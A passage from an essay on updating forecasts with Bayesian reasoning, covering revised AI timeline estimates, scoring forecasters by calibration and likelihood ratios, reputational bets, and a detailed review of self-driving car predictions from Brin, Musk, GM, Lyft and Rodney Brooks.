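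A series of small changes in one direction is therefore poor evidence of irrationality. People do sometimes update too slowly, which produces the same pattern. An observer can tell the difference only by checking many of the person's forecasts for calibration.

### Adding news about progress

What AI systems learned to do during a year usually matters more than the fact that the year passed. Suppose the observer of the tax forecast wants to know whether, by January 2028, an AI system has run a small accountancy firm's tax work for a month without help. The observer thinks the chance of this is 60% if the full system arrives in 2028, 40% if it arrives in 2029, 20% if it arrives between 2030 and 2034, and 10% if it arrives later or never.

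To combine this with the calendar, the observer crosses out the past years as before. They then multiply each remaining chance by the probability of the news given that date, and scale the results up to 100%. In rounded figures:

| The system arrives | Calendar alone | An AI system ran the firm | No AI system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| in 2028 | 33% | 56% | 21% |
| in 2029 | 22% | 25% | 21% |
| from 2030 to 2034 | 27% | 15% | 33% |
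| later, or never | 18% | 5% | 25% |
| Median date | October 2029 | November 2028 | April 2031 |

Depending on the news, the median falls anywhere from eleven months earlier to eighteen months later than the passage of time alone would put it. The observer should not also count the missing tax system as news, because ruling out the past years already accounts for it.

Published forecasts show the same imbalance. In the three months before April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. If their forecasts had been exponential, three months without such an AI would have moved both dates three months later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. In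 August, after progress had been closer to its expectations, the project changed its dates only slightly. Its three methods, which extrapolated task length, the speed-up of programmers and AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. This agreement gave Kokotajlo some confidence, though the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three.

METR's report on Anthropic then moved the dates much further. Less than three months before Lifland and colleagues responded to the report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. They all now think 2027 is likely. One of their methods was a computer version of the table above. They simulated many possible courses of AI progress and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date among these was February 2027. When they also required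 a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median was later, because that implied slower growth.

This method is weaker when the news is a big surprise, as it was here. The simulations that Lifland and colleagues kept came from one edge of the model's range, and the model may be wrong in other ways. They looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusions, so their simpler extrapolations, which mostly pointed to the second half of 2027 or to 2028, are a useful check.

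The observer also has to decide how much to trust the news. Anthropic said that it redacted evidence from METR's report to avoid helping other AI developers, and METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. In the tax example, suppose there is an even chance that the report about the accountancy firm would have appeared whatever the true date. The median then moves from October 2029 to about March 2029, a little over half as far as it would if the observer trusted the report completely.

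Deliberate delays need different treatment. If governments stopped AI development for a year, the observer should make every remaining date a year later and leave the chances unchanged.

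## Working out how far to trust the forecaster

Once the observer has a new date for the event, they can ask what the miss shows about the forecaster who gave the old date. To answer, they need at least two competing hypotheses about the forecaster.

### Calibrated or biased

Suppose the observer thinks the tax forecaster is either calibrated or biased towards early dates, and considers the two equally likely. The observer guesses that if the forecaster is biased, events the forecaster calls 80% likely by a date happen by then 30% of the time, and events called 50% likely happen by then 20% of the time.

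Suppose you start with even odds that the forecaster is calibrated rather than biased. If they said "80% by January 2027", the chance of a miss was 0.2 if they are calibrated and 0.7 if they are biased. The odds become 2 to 7, so the probability that they are calibrated falls to 22%. If they said "50% by January 2027", those chances were 0.5 and 0.8, so the odds become 5 to 8 and the probability falls only to 38%.

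| What the forecaster said | Chance they are calibrated, after a miss | Chance they are calibrated, after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| "80% by the date" | 22% | 73% |
| "50% by the date" | 38% | 71% |

With these numbers, the stated confidence makes a large difference after a miss and almost none after a hit.

The observer can also work out how to read the forecaster's next claim. Before the miss, the observer would have read an "80%" from this person as 55%, halfway between 80% and 30%. After the miss, the observer would read it as about 41%. For the more cautious forecaster, the reading of a "50%" falls only from 35% to about 32%.

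These results depend somewhat on how inaccurate the observer thinks biased forecasters are. If a biased forecaster's 80% claims came true only 15% of the time, then after the miss there would be a 19% chance that the forecaster is calibrated, instead of 22%. If the bias were mild and 60% of those claims came true, the chance would be 33%.

The starting odds matter more. Even odds are only an illustration, and the observer should replace them with odds based on how similar forecasts turned out, such as those about self-driving cars, expert systems and AGI. If nine in ten forecasters of this kind set their dates too early, a miss at 80% confidence lowers the chance that this one is calibrated from 10% to about 3%, so nearly all of the distrust comes from the other forecasters' records.

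### Dates that come without a probability

The tax forecaster actually published only "by January 2027", with no probability. The observer can list the probabilities the forecaster might have meant, weight them by how well they fit the wording, and average the chance of a miss across them. If 80% and 50% seem equally likely readings, the chance of a miss was 0.35 for a calibrated forecaster and 0.75 for a biased one. After the miss, there is a 32% chance that the forecaster is calibrated.

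The observer should choose the weights from the original wording and ignore what anyone says after the date has passed, because by then the forecaster has a reason to remember meaning 35% and their critics have a reason to remember it as 90%.

Forecasters benefit from giving a date without a probability. If the tax system had arrived on time, the bare date would have left a 72% chance that the forecaster was calibrated, about the same as an explicit "80%" would have. But after a miss, a bare date lowers that chance less. An observer who wants people to publish probabilities could announce that they will read every bare date as, say, 80%. This rule would be a way to change forecasters' behaviour, and the observer shouldn't treat the 80% as an estimate of what they meant.

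A long track record removes most of the difficulty. If half of a forecaster's bare dates have come true in the past, the observer can treat the next one as 50% likely, whatever probability the forecaster had in mind.

### The early forecaster and the sceptic

An observer is often choosing between two forecasters. Suppose an early forecaster and a sceptic each gave a lognormal forecast of when the tax system would arrive. The early forecaster's median was 2 years away, with a sigma of 0.5, which implies about a two-thirds chance of arrival between 1.2 and 3.3 years after the forecast. The sceptic's median was 20 years away, with a sigma of 0.7, which implies the same chance of arrival between about 10 and 40 years.

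After three years there is no system. The early forecaster gave that outcome a 21% chance and the sceptic 99.7%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by about 5 to 1.

Now suppose the system arrives at the end of the third year. The observer should compare the probability each forecaster had put on an arrival around then, which was about 19% per year for the early forecaster and about 0.5% per year for the sceptic. The evidence now favours the early forecaster by about 40 to 1, even though their median date was a year too early.

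| Years since the forecast | Still no system | The system arrives then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 for the sceptic | 310 to 1 for the early forecaster |
| 3 | 5 to 1 for the sceptic | 40 to 1 for the early forecaster |
| 4 | 12 to 1 for the sceptic | 8 to 1 for the early forecaster |
| 5 | 29 to 1 for the sceptic | 2 to 1 for the early forecaster |
| 6 | 68 to 1 for the sceptic | 2 to 1 for the sceptic |

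The two columns use different parts of the forecasts. For a pending miss, the observer uses the survival probability, which covers every later date, including "never". For a late arrival, they use only the probability near the date the event happened. The early forecaster's distribution has little probability left after three years, but most of it falls soon after that, while nearly all of the sceptic's is decades away.

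An observer who moves 5 to 1 towards the sceptic during the wait hasn't made a mistake if the system then appears. When it does, they should multiply the odds by about 190 in the early forecaster's favour, which gives a combined ratio of roughly 40 to 1 (190 divided by 5). This already includes the three empty years, so it replaces the old ratio. An observer who still holds those years against the early forecaster is counting them twice.

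The sceptic had the worse forecast in that case, but a less confident sceptic would have done much better. With the same median of 20 years and a sigma of 1.2, the late arrival favours the early forecaster by only 6 to 1. During the wait, the evidence would still have favoured this sceptic by 4.5 to 1, almost as strongly as it favoured the original one.

A pending miss is also poor evidence for the sceptic's date. Suppose a third person had a median of 6 years and a sigma of 0.7. After three years without the system, the evidence favours that person over the early forecaster by 4 to 1, but favours the sceptic over that person by only 1.2 to 1. The observer has learned that two years was probably too short, but very little about whether the right figure is six years or twenty.

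Sceptics can build up good records for a long time before anything tests them. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) looked back at estimates of the risk of nuclear war made in 1997. Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons put the risk over the following ten years at 5% on average, against 13% for other forecasters. There was no war, so the specialists had better Brier scores, at 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

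The log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, is recommended for rare and important events. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.998 and one who gave it 5% gets 0.90, which are close, but their log scores are −6.9 and −3.0. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so an observer who adds up log scores over independent forecasts is applying Bayes' rule.

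### Luck and skill

The mathematics department at the University of York has run tournaments for years in which people give probabilities for World Cup football matches. MacKay won the first, in 2010, by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) that the win was probably luck.

MacKay first imagines a contest between someone who knows the true probability of every event and someone whose probabilities are always off by 10 percentage points. For events with a true probability of 50%, the weaker forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by 0.1 squared, or 0.01. But luck typically moves that forecaster's score on a single question by about 0.1, ten times as much. The effect of luck on an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes 100 questions to bring it down to 0.01. Even then, the weaker forecaster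 has a 16% chance of winning. After 400 questions, the chance is about 2%.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so an observer has to compare two forecasters with each other. Suppose they give probabilities q and r to the same event, and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The gap between their Brier scores is

(q − x)² − (r − x)² = (q − r)(q + r − 2x)

Luck enters only through x. If the event's true probability is p, the variance of x is p(1 − p), so the variance of the gap is 4p(1 − p)(q − r)². Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, the variance of the gap is never more than (q − r)². Averaging over N independent questions divides the variance by N. The standard deviation of the gap between the two average scores is therefore at most

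δ / √N

where δ is the typical difference between the two forecasters' probabilities (strictly, the root mean square).

MacKay applies this to two people whose probabilities typically differ by 0.1. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is at most 0.1 divided by 10, or 0.01. Luck alone rarely produces a gap of more than two standard deviations, so the observer can be fairly sure that one of them is better only if their scores differ by more than 0.02.

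By the same bound, a shorter record is enough when the two forecasters disagree more. If one of them is exactly right, the expected gap is δ², which reaches two standard deviations once N is about 4/δ². That is 400 questions when δ is 0.1 and only 16 when δ is 0.5. Early forecasters and sceptics about AI often disagree by as much as 0.5, so a few dozen independent questions could separate them. One question can't, because the effect of luck can then be as large as δ, which is always bigger than the expected gap of δ².

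### Finding good forecasters sooner

Few people who forecast AI have even 16 independent predictions on record, and tournament organisers have a similar problem with newcomers. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the standard solution, which produced the first superforecasters. The organisers start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that can be answered within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

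Researchers have been looking for faster ways to identify skilled forecasters. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) focuses on how organisers score forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the possible signs of skill into five groups, roughly from strongest to weakest: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour such as how often a person revises their forecasts, results on reasoning tests, and expertise. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy across a wide range of events. An article of the same name in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, written by someone who took part in the original superforecasting project, adds that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

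Judging forecasters by how closely they agree with the crowd is attractive because the observer doesn't have to wait for any event to happen. But most of the forecasters Todd scored had underestimated AI, so this method would probably have marked down the most accurate ones.

Skill in forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. Todd's superforecasters, who had earned their title on geopolitical questions, did worse than AI experts on questions about AI. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises the same concern about AI systems that make forecasts, which may score well on one set of questions and poorly on others. An observer should give most weight to a person's past forecasts about AI, even if there are only a few.

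### Ten misses from one model

The formula δ/√N assumes independent questions, but AI forecasters often derive many dates from one model of progress. If that model overestimates the speed of progress, all the dates will be too early.

Suppose the tax forecaster gave ten milestones a 50% chance each of arriving by January 2027, and all ten missed. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have had about a 0.1% chance of missing all ten. A biased forecaster with an 80% chance of missing each date would have had about an 11% chance, so the result is about 110 times as likely if the forecaster is biased in this way.

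Now suppose all ten dates rest on one assumption about how fast AI's error rates fall. If the assumption holds, each milestone has a 90% chance of arriving on time, and if it fails, each has a 10% chance. A calibrated forecaster's assumption holds half the time, and a biased forecaster's holds one time in eight, so the chance of missing any single date is still 50% for one and 80% for the other. The chance of missing all ten is now very different:

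| What the observer sees | Chance if calibrated | Chance if biased | Evidence for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One miss | 50% | 80% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Ten independent misses | 0.1% | 11% | 110 to 1 |
| Ten misses that share one assumption | 17% | 31% | 1.75 to 1 |

In this example, ten misses count for barely more than one. Most real cases will fall between this and ten fully separate misses, because a shared assumption rarely decides everything. The observer can estimate how much the misses should count by working out how many separate mistakes the forecaster would have had to make. Wrong dates for automated tax returns and automated bookkeeping probably come from the same mistake, while a wrong date for a new chip factory probably comes from a different one.

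Someone who says "2027" in five interviews has made one forecast. The same applies to sceptics and to successful forecasters. Someone who makes ten correct predictions by extending one trend has been right about one thing. Forecasters can also share a mistake, so when most of them underestimate AI at once, the observer shouldn't count dozens of separate failures.

### Reputational bets

An observer who calculates likelihood ratios after the event has to guess what each side would have expected, and each side can dispute the guess. Tetlock and colleagues propose "reputational bets" to avoid this. Before the result is known, each side states how likely an outcome is if its view is right and agrees how much the result should change its mind.

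Their own study shows why they want this. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat well-educated generalists at predicting which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. People who think long-range forecasting is hopeless can cite the border result, and people who think it is possible can cite the weapons result. Neither side had said in advance what would count against its view, so each could explain away the result that didn't fit.

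In their example, sceptics think there is a 10% chance that a future study will find that experts have a sizeable advantage on forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and their opponents think there is a 50% chance. If the study finds the advantage, everyone should multiply their odds that the opponents are right by 5 (50% to 10%). If it doesn't, everyone should multiply their odds that the sceptics are right by 1.8 (90% to 50%). The possible update against the sceptics is larger because they made the more confident claim.

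The two sides could do the same for the tax system without waiting for it to arrive, by betting on whether an AI system will run a small accountancy firm's tax work for a month by January 2028. If the early forecaster says 60% and the sceptic says 15%, success would favour the early forecaster by 4 to 1, and failure would favour the sceptic by about 2 to 1.

Redwood Research came close to making such a bet about Anthropic's date. It named signs of progress that, if they appeared by June 2026, would raise its own probability from 6% to about 15%. That would raise the odds from about 0.064 to 0.176, so Redwood was committing to a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Anthropic never stated a matching figure, so Redwood had to guess the company's side of the bet.

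People can still refuse to honor a bet they have lost. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers grade each side on how forcefully it dismisses unwelcome results and whether its explanations lead to new, testable predictions. A side that backs out of a bet without a testable reason fails. The researchers admit that the grades are partly subjective, but expect the worst offenders to stand out.

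The choice of questions is another weak point. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should avoid hard questions, even if they know the exact probabilities. For instance, someone whose average is 0.09 should skip every event with a true probability between 10% and 90%. AI forecasters choose their own questions, so a sceptic could get an excellent average by predicting every year that robots won't run the government. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that each side nominate difficult but fair questions for the other.

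### A record long enough to use

The annual State of AI Report (2026) has one of the longest public records of dated AI forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

With 69 predictions, the observed rate of full hits has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from luck alone. The true rate is probably within two standard deviations of the observed one, between about 36% and 60%. Someone who knows nothing else about one of the nine predictions for 2027 can therefore give it roughly an even chance.

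Scores for smaller parts of the record are much less reliable. Counting partial hits as half, the report's authors scored 75% on industry and 38% on investment in the predictions they made from 2018 to 2024, but those figures come from only ten and four predictions respectively. An observer should apply shrinkage, which means moving only part of the way from the overall rate towards these noisy results. If the observer gives the overall rate for those years, 59%, the weight of ten predictions, the estimates become 67% for industry and 53% for investment. The authors may well be better at predicting what AI companies will do than what investors will do, but the evidence is thin.

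The forecasters attach no probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or say whether they are calibrated. If they meant "50%" each time, they should have expected about 34 or 35 full hits, and their 33 would be almost perfect calibration. If they meant "80%", they should have expected 55, and 33 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The probability of this record under each of an observer's hypotheses about the forecasters therefore depends heavily on which they meant.

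We also can't tell how hard the questions were. The authors reasonably argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. Getting 48% of them right took a lot of skill if outsiders would have given those events a 20% chance on average, but none if they would have given them 50%. An independent forecaster's probability for each prediction, recorded at the time, would have settled this.

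The authors also do the grading themselves. They publish a justification for each grade and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial ones. If every partial hit counted as a full one, the hit rate would be 67%.

They say their misses were mostly errors of timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. They graded that a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Their 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model also came true late.

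The forecasters count these late arrivals as misses, which is right for measuring whether their one-year predictions come true within a year. But when comparing the forecasters with a sceptic, a late arrival can favour whoever predicted it too early. That comparison would require going back through all 23 misses to record which events have since happened, when, and which are still pending, because two well-chosen late arrivals can't stand in for the other 21 misses.

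## The record of self-driving car forecasts

Company heads and engineers published many dates for self-driving cars between 2012 and 2019. Most of those dates have passed, and driverless taxis now run in some American cities, so an observer can see which forecasts were merely late.

One way to measure lateness is the slippage factor, which is the time an event took divided by the time the forecast gave it. If someone forecasts a self-driving car in two years and it arrives after six, the factor is 3. If the car still hasn't arrived, the time elapsed so far gives only a minimum for the factor, which rises every day.

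The table uses 2024 as the year of arrival for Brin's two factors. By then Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, was running a driverless taxi service in San Francisco.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Position in December 2026 | Slippage factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People can experience self-driving cars within five years | Arrived late | 2.4 |
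| Brin, the same day | Commercially available within a decade | Arrived late | 1.2 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | A fully autonomous Tesla in 2018 | Arrived in 2026, but only as a taxi | About 3.7 |
| Chris Urmson, Google, October 2015 | A self-driving car on sale in about four years | Pending | At least 2.8 |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume driverless cars in a ride service in 2021 | Ford has no such service | At least 1.9 |
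| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides autonomous within five years | Pending | At least 2 |
| Zimmer, the same essay | Private car ownership all but over in major US cities by 2025 | Pending | At least 1.1 |
| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019 | GM gave up in 2024, when Waymo had fleets in three cities | About 3, counting Waymo |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020 | About 1,300 | At least 4.5 |

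Brin made both forecasts on the day California's governor signed a driverless car bill at Google. Mountain View Voice (2012) quoted him as saying that people could "count on one hand the number of years" before they would experience the technology. *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reported that he expected it to be commercially available within a decade. Critics who quote only the first forecast make him look about twice as wrong as critics who quote only the second.

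Brin's factors also depend on which service counts. In 2019 Waymo started a driverless taxi service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. If that service counts, his first forecast has a factor of 1.4 and his second came true three years early. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, doesn't count it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), he objected that Waymo gave very few rides there, that staff watched the cars constantly, and that human drivers sometimes had to come and take over.

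Several of these forecasts were really goals. Urmson, who ran Google's project, said in a talk that his eldest son would be due to take his driving test in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" (BBC, *TED 2015*, 2015). Fortune (2015) reported that when a reporter later asked him when people could buy such a car, he gave a timeline of four years and again called it his goal. Ford wrote of its "intent" in a press release that Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprinted.

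GM's president, Dan Ammann, told investors that the technology would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). This condition doesn't excuse the miss, because GM was forecasting that rate of change. An outside event, such as a government ban on testing, would have been a better excuse.

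### Where driverless taxis run in late 2026

Waymo has by far the largest service in the United States. It grew from five cities at the end of 2025 to 14 in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleets, reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), range from a few dozen cars in Denver to more than 1,200 in San Francisco and add up to at least 3,600. In October, Waymo opened the service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (*From the road*, 2026).

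In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove an average of 3.9 million miles a week with no staff on board. After Musk declared that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's best week up to late October was 558,000 miles.

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat of each car. By late July 2026 the service had driven 380,000 miles without an employee in the car, and by September 3 more than a million, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Outsiders found it hard to tell when the cars began driving without employees. In August, Bonk (2026) could say only that they appeared to be running on their own, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. In early December, Kothari reported in *Tesla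 Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida. Some are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

Amazon's Zoox is much smaller. In mid-2026 it covered parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, thought it was still not really available to the public.

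Urmson's car for private buyers hasn't arrived. Tesla suggested in October that it might deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, but Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that owners wouldn't be able to use them.

### Whether remote help disqualifies a driverless taxi

Nobody sits in the driver's seat of a Waymo, but Brooks lists three groups of people who help the cars. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote operators can tell a car, for example, to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers left open.

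A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how important the second group was. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, but the cars sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes junctions that filled up with waiting Waymos.

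Brooks argues that today's self-driving cars aren't what the forecasters promised. In 2017 people took "self-driving" to mean that a car would need no human control once someone told it where to go. The industry calls this level 4 if the car can do it only in certain areas or weather, and level 5 if it can do it everywhere. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that remote operators were believed to step in every few miles.

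Waymo's filings with California's regulator suggest that remote staff step in much less often. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The filings may leave out questions that staff answer while a car keeps moving, so this rate may not be quite comparable with the earlier figure.

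How much remote help matters depends on what the forecaster promised. Brin forecast what people would be able to experience within five years, and a passenger in San Francisco does experience a car without a driver. Ford promised a level 4 vehicle, so remote help would matter more for its forecast. GM also told investors that it could cut the cost of a ride from about $2.50 a mile to below $1 by 2025, which is harder for a company that has to pay remote operators.

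Whichever definition observers choose, they should apply it to both optimists and sceptics. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would let riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032. If remote help means that Waymo doesn't count as driverless, Brooks could still prove right, and Brin's first forecast is overdue and still unfulfilled. If Waymo does count, Brin's forecast came true seven years late and Brooks was at least eight years too pessimistic.

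Brooks has been reluctant to choose. He wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he had predicted for 2032 or later, but he classed it as "hemming and hawing", partly because of the remote help and partly because Waymo rarely drops him right at his house. In mid-2026, when he reviewed another 2018 prediction, about driverless taxis in 50 cities, he relaxed his definition to allow remote operators but still excluded services with a safety driver in the front. That definition is more useful, since a company that needs an employee in every car hasn't removed the driver.

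### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks published his predictions on January 1, 2018, because he thought the industry's dates were absurd, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that an event will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. These are some of those about self-driving cars:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Correct |
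| Such taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Correct; Waymo passed 10 in 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 14 so far |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within an area of one major US city | 2032 | Waymo came close in 2024 |
| A profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | Correct, but nobody has built one |
| A major city keeps human drivers out of a sizeable area | 2027 | No city has announced one |

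Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars*, judged that Brooks's predictions had held up very well. Brooks largely agrees, though he thinks he was a little too optimistic overall.

He did far better than the industry. In 2017 he copied down 20 forecasts by car and technology executives from a website that collected them. By January 2026 the dates for 18 of them had passed, and he judged that none of the 18 had come true, on time or since.

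A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens before it. Brooks's prediction about self-parking garages will therefore stay correct even if nobody ever builds one. In 2022 he wondered whether he deserved credit for it, since he had expected companies to try and none had. His scorecard also doesn't include probabilities, so a sceptic could put every event far in the future without penalty.

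His recent judgements have been too pessimistic. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service and that a taxi without a steering wheel was years away from realistic deployment. Tesla put Cybercabs into service in Austin that September.

He also wrote in mid-2026 that Waymo would reach ten cities by the end of the year and couldn't then grow fivefold to 50 during 2027. Waymo reached 14 within weeks, so it now needs to grow about 3.6-fold to reach 50. It grew 2.8-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Fifty cities by the end of 2027 still looks unlikely, but it is far from impossible.

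### Which forecasts were only late

Forecasts that people would be able to ride in driverless cars were wrong mostly about timing. The cars developed roughly the way Brin described, in a limited number of cities. Their use is still more restricted than many people imagined. For example, Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 after several safety incidents.

GM's forecast got only the timing wrong for the technology, but it got the direction wrong for GM's own business. Its subsidiary, Cruise, ran a regular service in San Francisco before Waymo did, and then expanded to other cities. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a person whom another car had just hit. GM suspended Cruise's operations late that year and shut it down in December 2024. Investors who believed GM's forecast in 2017 were right to expect robotaxis in several dense cities, but they didn't benefit because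 the robotaxis belonged to another company.

Zimmer, the co-founder of Lyft, predicted in *Lyft Co-Founder* that networks of autonomous cars would become cheaper than owning a car, and that most city-dwellers would then stop using their own. He noted that the share of Americans aged 20 to 24 with a driving licence had already fallen from 92% in 1983 to 77% in 2014. Fortune (2016) reported that he expected private ownership to "all but end" in major cities by 2025. Lyft repeated the forecast in slides by Castor and also promised a billion autonomous rides a year by 2025.

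A billion rides a year is about 83 million a month. Waymo gave 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there so far, or about 51,000 a day in a state of some 39 million people. By Hubbard's figures, its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in California that quarter.

Nobody can yet say whether Zimmer was wrong about car ownership or only early. He claimed that people will give up their cars once robotaxis are cheap and plentiful, but robotaxis are still too scarce in most cities to test that fairly. His date was certainly wrong. His slippage factor is only 1.1 because the date passed so recently, so it makes his forecast look more accurate than it was.

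### One miss and a run of misses

Ford set one target for its driverless cars and missed it. Musk has been giving dates for autonomous Teslas since at least 2013, and has continued to set new dates after missing earlier ones.

Elon Musk's 2015 forecast of a fully autonomous Tesla in 2018 failed, as did his promise of a coast-to-coast autonomous drive in 2017. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists the coast-to-coast promise among six of his failed forecasts. In April 2019 he said there would be a million robotaxis by the end of 2020, and there were none. In October 2025 he said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of that year. By November the fleet had about 30, and he was talking about doubling it.

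Likelihood ratios show how quickly a record like this should change an observer's mind. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a biased forecaster's "80%" claims come true 30% of the time and their "50%" claims 20% of the time. Each miss at 80% confidence is then 3.5 times as probable if the forecaster is biased as if they are calibrated, and each miss at 50% is 1.6 times as probable. The ratios multiply:

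| Misses in a row | Evidence for bias if each claim was "80%" | Evidence for bias if each claim was "50%" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 12 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 43 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 150 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |

Musk gave the dates of 2017 and 2018 before either had failed, and both depended on Tesla solving the same problem, so it is fairer to count them as one miss. The promises of 2019 and 2025 bring the total to three misses. Starting from even odds, an observer who took each promise to mean an 80% chance should give a 2% chance that Musk is calibrated on this subject, compared with 22% for a forecaster who missed once. An observer who took each promise to mean a 50% chance should give about 20%.

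Multiplying the ratios treats the three misses as independent. That is roughly fair here, because Musk made his later forecasts after the earlier ones had failed. A calibrated forecaster who has just been wrong by years would put the next date further away or express less confidence in it. The misses are still partly dependent, since a forecaster may not discover a mistake quickly, so 43 to 1 is probably somewhat too high.

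After three misses at "80%", the observer should read Musk's next "80%" as about 31%. Further misses will hardly change that figure, because it can't fall below the 30% that the observer assumed for a biased forecaster. After that, it is more useful to re-estimate how biased he is, and his record suggests that 30% may be too high.

Elon Musk promised a million driverless Tesla taxis for 2020. They arrived in 2026, and a fleet of 1,300 is about 0.13% of the number he promised. Their arrival counts in his favour against people who thought Tesla would never manage it, but it doesn't improve his record on dates.

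### What base rate the record supports

Brooks's list of executives' forecasts is the best evidence for a base rate, because he wrote it in 2017, before anyone knew the outcomes. The Keenable list can't provide one because it contains 44 failed forecasts about AI and no successful ones. Only two of the 44 were too pessimistic, but that may partly be because people rarely check pessimistic forecasts later.

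None of the 18 forecasts on Brooks's list came true on time. An observer with no prior idea of how often such forecasts succeed can estimate the success rate with a standard rule, which adds one to the number of hits and two to the number of forecasts. That gives 1 in 20, or 5%. But the companies were all making similar assumptions about how fast the technology would improve. If their 18 misses count as only about three independent ones, the same rule gives 1 in 5, or 20%. Brooks's strict definition of self-driving probably doesn't matter much, since under a looser one most of the forecasts that changed would still have come true late.

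The nine slippage factors in the first table have a median of 2.4. Five of them are minimums, so the true median will be higher. An observer in 2017 who heard an executive say "two years" should have expected about five years at the earliest.

Dates for expanding an existing service have been much more reliable. Waymo named two new cities for 2025 and five for 2026, and opened in all seven on time. The same rule gives an 8 in 9 chance, or 89%, that the next city it announces will also open on time. Tesla's plan to start running Cybercabs in Miami on December 10 is more like these expansions than like Musk's yearly promises, because Tesla already runs Cybercabs in two other cities.

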